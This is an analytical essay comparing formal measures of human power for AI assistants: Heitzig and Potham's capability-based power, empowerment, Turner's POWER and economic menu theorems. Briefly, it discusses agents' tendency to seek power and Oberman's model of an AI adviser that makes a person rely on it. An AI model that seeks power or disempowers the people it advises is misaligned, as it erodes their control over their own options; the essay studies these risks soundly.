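Heitzig and Potham want a number that an AI system could use to protect the power of the people around it. They object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, so they base their own measure on goals.

Their derivation first gives each goal an attainability c. It is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the person has no chance of reaching it. Otherwise it depends only on the distribution of attainabilities one step later. Together with an independence axiom from decision theory, this gives

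c(s) = Φ(E[φ(c(s′))])

where φ and Φ are continuous, increasing functions. The axioms don't determine these functions. Heitzig and Potham make what they call a "pragmatic choice" of the simplest ones, φ(x) = x and Φ(y) = γy. This makes c the discounted probability of reaching the goal.

They then combine the attainabilities into one score, using the axioms in the table.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it adds to the formula |
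|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | The score depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are | All goals enter in the same way |
| Strict increase | The score rises continuously with each attainability | Every goal counts |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher | The score is F(Σ f(c)), with f and F increasing |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with c = 0 changes nothing | f(0) = 0 |
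| Reliability | Moving attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score | f curves upwards |
| Delay | Multiplying all attainabilities by the same factor never changes which state ranks higher | f is a power, c^ζ |
| Additivity | The scores of independent systems add up | F is a logarithm |

The result is the formula for capability-based power:

Power = log₂ Σ c^ζ, with ζ > 1

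The axiom about unreachable goals rules out dividing the sum by the number of goals, because adding an unreachable goal would then lower the score.

The delay axiom rules out most upward curves. If f(c) were c + c², one goal with an attainability of 1 would score 2, and two goals with 0.6 each would score 1.92 together. After a delay that halves every attainability, the single goal would score 0.75 and the pair 0.78, so the order would reverse. If f(c) is a pure power of c, halving every attainability multiplies both sums by the same number, so the order stays the same.

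The reason for taking the logarithm of the number of options is that the values for independent choices then add. If a person can choose any of four meals and, independently, any of eight films, there are 32 combinations. The base-2 logarithm turns 4 × 8 = 32 into 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

Only the reliability axiom requires the exponent to exceed 1. Suppose two goals have attainabilities of 0.5 each, and a change makes them 0.6 and 0.4. With an exponent of 2, the sum rises from 0.50 to 0.52. With an exponent of 1 it stays at 1, and with an exponent of ½ it falls from 1.414 to 1.407. The other axioms alone would allow any positive exponent, including 1, which gives the same ranking as summed reachability in a one-step world.

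### Gaps in the derivation

The proof that the formula must use a logarithm multiplies the attainabilities of two independent goals to get the attainability of both together. This works for a single step without discounting, but it can fail with discounting. Suppose a person is certain to be able to have both a meal and a film one step from now. At a discount rate of 0.9, each goal has an attainability of 0.9. The pair also has an attainability of 0.9, because both goals can be reached in the same step, whereas multiplying would give 0.81. With discounting, the formula therefore violates its own additivity axiom.

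The choice of the logarithm is a limited problem, because it doesn't affect how the measure ranks states for one person. It only matters for the units, for gambles and for comparisons between people. In their earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham called the choice of this outer function "somewhat arbitrary".

The pragmatic choice of φ and Φ matters more. Suppose φ squares its input, and Φ takes the square root and multiplies it by γ. These functions also meet the axioms for attainability. A goal that the person reaches with probability p after one step then has an attainability of γ√p. With an exponent of 2, each such goal adds γ²p to the sum, so the measure ranks outcomes by summed reachability and gives no extra weight to reliability. With a cube and a cube root instead, the effective exponent on probability is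 ⅔, and many weak chances score higher than a few reliable ones with the same total probability.

The axioms require an exponent above 1 on attainability, but not on probability. The preference for reliable outcomes follows only if attainability is proportional to probability, which Heitzig and Potham assume rather than derive.

### Is reliability part of power?

Even with that assumption, the reliability axiom is the most open to doubt. Heitzig and Potham defend it with the intuition that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. But the axiom also applies to people with no choice at all. A person in a hall whose only door leads to the garden has a score of 0 bits. If the door leads to the garden or the cellar with equal probability, the score with an exponent of 2 is −1 bit, although the person controls nothing in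 either case.

The axiom can rank a person without choices above one who has some. The earlier state, in which an agent can aim at any of eight rooms and reaches its target 30 per cent of the time, scores −0.47 bits, less than the hall with one certain door. Empowerment, summed reachability and average attainable utility with independent uniform goals all rank the eight rooms higher. A smaller exponent would correct this example, but any exponent above 1 produces similar ones, because the sum is below 1 when a person's chance of reaching whichever of n outcomes they want is only slightly better than one in n.

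Heitzig and Potham argue from symmetry that the exponent ζ should be 2. With k possible outcomes, a person who fully controls the result scores log₂ k. If the same outcome always happens, the score is 0. If chance alone decides and all outcomes are equally likely, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They interpret this last case as nature being all-powerful and the person powerless, so its score should be as far below zero as the score for full control is above it. That requires ζ = 2, which gives scores of 3, 0 and −3 bits in the three cases when there are eight outcomes.

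The argument only works if nature's power should count against the person's. A person whose future becomes less predictable hasn't necessarily become less able to influence it, though an assistant might still reasonably want to reduce uncertainty. People also disagree about whether to prefer certainty, since more participants in the gold-collecting game favoured possible outcomes than certain ones.

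Neutrality is also doubtful because the score depends on how someone divides up the goals, as with the meals and the storeroom shelves. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state a goal instead. In a noiseless world where no two paths lead to the same state, the score is then log₂ Σ γ^(ζd), where d is the number of steps to each state. This is the logarithm of total discounted reachability, with γ^ζ as the discount rate. Their suggestion removes the choice of goals but brings back the difficulty of counting exact states.

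### Oberman's four requirements

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* starts from a narrower question, how much power a person loses by relying on an AI adviser. Oberman requires a measure to:

1. work without a distribution over reward functions;
2. track the ability to make outcomes different, not how valuable the reachable outcomes already are;
3. equal zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and match the power of an agent acting directly when the person follows all of them;
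4. allow a subtraction that gives the person's loss in terms of what they could attain.

He rejects POWER because it fails the first two requirements. Empowerment meets both, but he finds that it fails the fourth, because the number of bits lost doesn't show what the person can still attain by their own standards. He keeps it only as a sanity check. The dominance order meets every requirement it can express, and it supports his result that greater reliance never increases the person's power. But it leaves many pairs unranked, so it can't provide a loss index or a threshold at which an adviser starts to cultivate reliance.

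Oberman uses two measures, one for what the person can guarantee and one for how much the adviser can change. He argues that no single symmetric measure would work, because it would either credit the adviser with the person's own resourcefulness or overlook a message that changes nothing now but removes options. The adviser's ability to do damage also counts as power, which suits a measure of threat but not one of welfare.

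These requirements don't single out one formula either. Only the adviser's measure meets the third, and only the person's meets the fourth. The person's measure also doesn't clearly separate steering from luck. In an example from one of Oberman's proofs, a person has only one available action, so they can't steer, yet they start with the highest possible value. If the adviser's influence moves them to a bad state they can't leave, the index eventually records the largest possible loss. That is a sensible measure of harm, but it counts good luck as something the person had the power to secure.

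### What economists proved about menus

Economists have studied the same problem using menus, or opportunity sets, from which a person will later choose one option. *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides by Ryan (2012), distinguishes theorems that lead to a definite ranking rule, such as counting the options, from theorems that only prove that some hidden structure exists, such as a utility function.

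Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved a theorem that leads to a definite rule. Their three axioms are:

- All menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

Together, these axioms mean that menus must be ranked by the number of options they contain. A menu with only the garden ranks equal to a menu with only the attic. If we add the cellar to both, "garden and cellar" ranks equal to "attic and cellar". The cellar alone also ranks equal to the kitchen alone, and adding the attic to both shows that "attic and cellar" ranks equal to "attic and kitchen". So "garden and cellar" ranks equal to "attic and kitchen", even though they share no options. Repeating these steps shows that all menus of the same size rank equally, and the second axiom ranks larger menus above smaller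 ones.

Pattanaik and Xu call this counting principle "naive". The third axiom is probably the source of the problem. A train and a red bus offer equal freedom when each is the only option. Under the axiom, adding a blue bus to both leaves them equal, yet a train and a bus seem to offer a more useful choice than two buses that differ only in colour. Heitzig and Potham's independence axiom has the same structure. Their formula also reduces to counting when every goal is a single outcome that the person can either attain for certain or not at all.

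David Kreps took a different approach in 1979. He considered someone who chooses a menu now without knowing what they will want later. He assumed that adding options never makes a menu worse. He also assumed that if some extra options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. A ranking of finite menus meets these conditions exactly when one can write it as

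V(A) = sum over tastes t of (max over x in A of U(x, t))

This is attainable utility summed over possible goals, with any probabilities absorbed into U. Under the theorem, the two buses can count as one option if they have equal utility under every taste. Counting options is also a special case, with one taste for each option. But the theorem doesn't identify one set of tastes.

Kreps's result covers options whose outcomes are certain. In 2001, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended it to menus of lotteries, which makes it relevant to noisy worlds. Their crucial addition is another independence axiom, which requires that if menu A ranks above menu B, it still does after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third menu. Given this axiom, continuity and the condition that larger menus are never worse, the ranking must again follow the average, over possible tastes, of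 the best expected utility each menu offers.

In a one-step world, an agent's feasible set is a menu of lotteries, so the theorem applies directly. If a ranking of feasible sets is continuous, never places a set lower for having extra options, and keeps two sets in the same order when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third, then it ranks sets by average attainable utility for some collection of goals. The guard who takes the agent to room 1 half the time performs such a mixture, and he reversed the order of two states under both empowerment and capability-based power.

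This gives attainable utility a better foundation than the intuition that power is the ability to pursue many goals. If a guard takes control half the time and does the same thing in both halls, it is hard to see why that should reverse the ranking of the options the agent has in each hall the rest of the time. Empowerment allows this reversal because it depends on how recognisable the agent's actions are, which matters to someone sending messages but not to someone who only wants to reach a room.

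The theorem still doesn't determine which goal distribution to use. It identifies which tastes affect the ranking but not how probable they are, because doubling a taste's probability has the same effect as doubling its utilities. Requiring all states without a choice to score the same narrows the options only a little, because many goal distributions give every outcome the same average reward.

### How the measures score

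The next table assumes a single undiscounted step and an agent that sees everything and acts optimally. It uses the logarithm of summed reachability and subtracts ½ from POWER with independent uniform goals, so that both can equal zero. "Prefers reliability" means ranking a choice between two certain outcomes above a choice between two coin tosses with four different results. The last row adds the mixing condition from economics.

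| Requirement | Empowerment | Summed reachability | POWER, uniform goals | Attainable utility, chosen goals | Capability-based power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls when options are added | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero without control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on goals | No |
| Unaffected by uncontrollable detail | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on goals | No |
| Additive over independent systems | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on goals | Yes |
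| Prefers reliability | No | No | Yes | Depends on goals | Yes |
| Sensitive to stakes | No | No | No | Depends on goals | No |
| Needs no goal distribution | Yes | Yes | No | No | Needs a list of goals |
| Same order after mixing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each measure fails in some simple case. Empowerment and summed reachability give 1 bit to two doors that each lead to a known room, but also to two doors that each lead at random to one of two rooms, with no room shared between the doors. These measures can't distinguish the light switch from the dam gate, and neither can POWER with uniform goals. Recording an irrelevant coin toss lowers both POWER and capability-based power. Two independent switches have a POWER of 0.167 each but 0.30 together, so POWER isn't additive. Capability-based power is negative in the hall where a coin toss decides everything, and it can reflect the stakes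 only if someone lists more goals for the dam than for the light.

Possible and certain reachability do worse, because neither is constant when the agent has no control and recording a coin toss changes both.

No formula can meet all these requirements, because some of them contradict each other. For example, suppose an agent can choose between two doors, one that always leads to the garden and one that always leads to the cellar. Now suppose a coin is tossed in each room and the result counts as part of the outcome, so that each door has two possible outcomes instead of one. A measure that ignores details the agent can't control must give the same score as before, while one that favors reliable outcomes must give a lower score. Which is right depends on whether anyone cares how the coin lands, and a measure that treats all outcomes alike doesn't include that information.

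Heitzig and Potham's reliability axiom also contradicts the requirement that a measure be zero when a person has no control. Under the axiom, one certain outcome must score strictly higher than an even chance of two, even if the person has no influence in either case.

Similarly, a measure that uses only transition probabilities can't be sensitive to stakes, because those probabilities are the same for the light switch and the dam gate. The column for chosen goals has only one outright failure, but whoever chooses the goals decides the results in most of the other rows.

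### Arguments for each approach

Turner and colleagues base their case for POWER on the dispositional view, and also prove that POWER behaves well within MDPs. It changes continuously with the discount rate from 0 to 1 inclusive. It can't exceed the average reward of the best state, and it reaches that limit if the agent can reach every state for certain in one step and can stay in any state. The theorem about menus of lotteries supports averaging over goals, but not any particular distribution of goals. The lack of support for a particular distribution is less of a problem for Turner and colleagues than it would be for a general measure, because they want to know what is optimal for most goals, which is already a question about a range of goals.

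Supporters of goal-free measures can reply that comparing power often doesn't require a number. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated final goals is more than 50 per cent likely to choose a path that makes a strictly larger set of lotteries available. This shows a tendency to seek power, but only for pairs that the dominance order ranks. Summed reachability ranks the other pairs without referring to goals, but its ranking is the same as the one produced by giving equal weight to indicator goals.

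The case for the capability view is strongest when people make mistakes. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular alternative. They pick the option they want 95 per cent of the time when there are two options, 53 per cent when there are 19 and 17 per cent when there are 100. With an exponent of 2, capability-based power is 0.86 bits for two options, 2.40 bits for 19 and 1.51 bits for 100. A robot that maximises capability-based power would therefore offer about 19 options, whereas one that maximises empowerment would offer as many as it could.

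A person with a hundred buttons who usually presses the wrong one doesn't seem very powerful, so the fall from 2.40 to 1.51 bits is reasonable. But the best number of options depends on the disputed exponent. It is about 10 with an exponent of 3 and about 38 with an exponent of 1.5, while with an exponent of 1, more options are always better. Finding this number also requires an accurate model of how people choose. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour, which would lead to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

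It may also be a mistake to look for a single measure, because "power" can refer to several quantities. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate capability-based power, goal revelation and empowerment through inequalities without equating them. In Oberman's model, theories of power correspond to different parts of the mathematics. Dahl's definition corresponds to the adviser's influence on behaviour. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described power that keeps options from being considered, which corresponds to a fall in what the person can guarantee. Philip Pettit considers people unfree if someone else merely has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily. By that standard, heavy reliance on the adviser is a loss even if the adviser is kind.

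This view explains why sensible requirements can conflict, and it lets researchers choose a measure that suits their question. An engineer who wants a robot to discover distinguishable skills has a good reason to use empowerment, while someone checking whether a patient can still get home needs a measure based on goals.

But an AI system that has to choose one action can't just report several measures. It could follow a rule that forbids any action that lowers any of them, but this can leave a person worse off. Suppose a robot has enabled the board of useless switches and could enable the doors to the four rooms instead. The change would lower the person's whole-path empowerment, so the rule would forbid it and leave the person stuck with the board.
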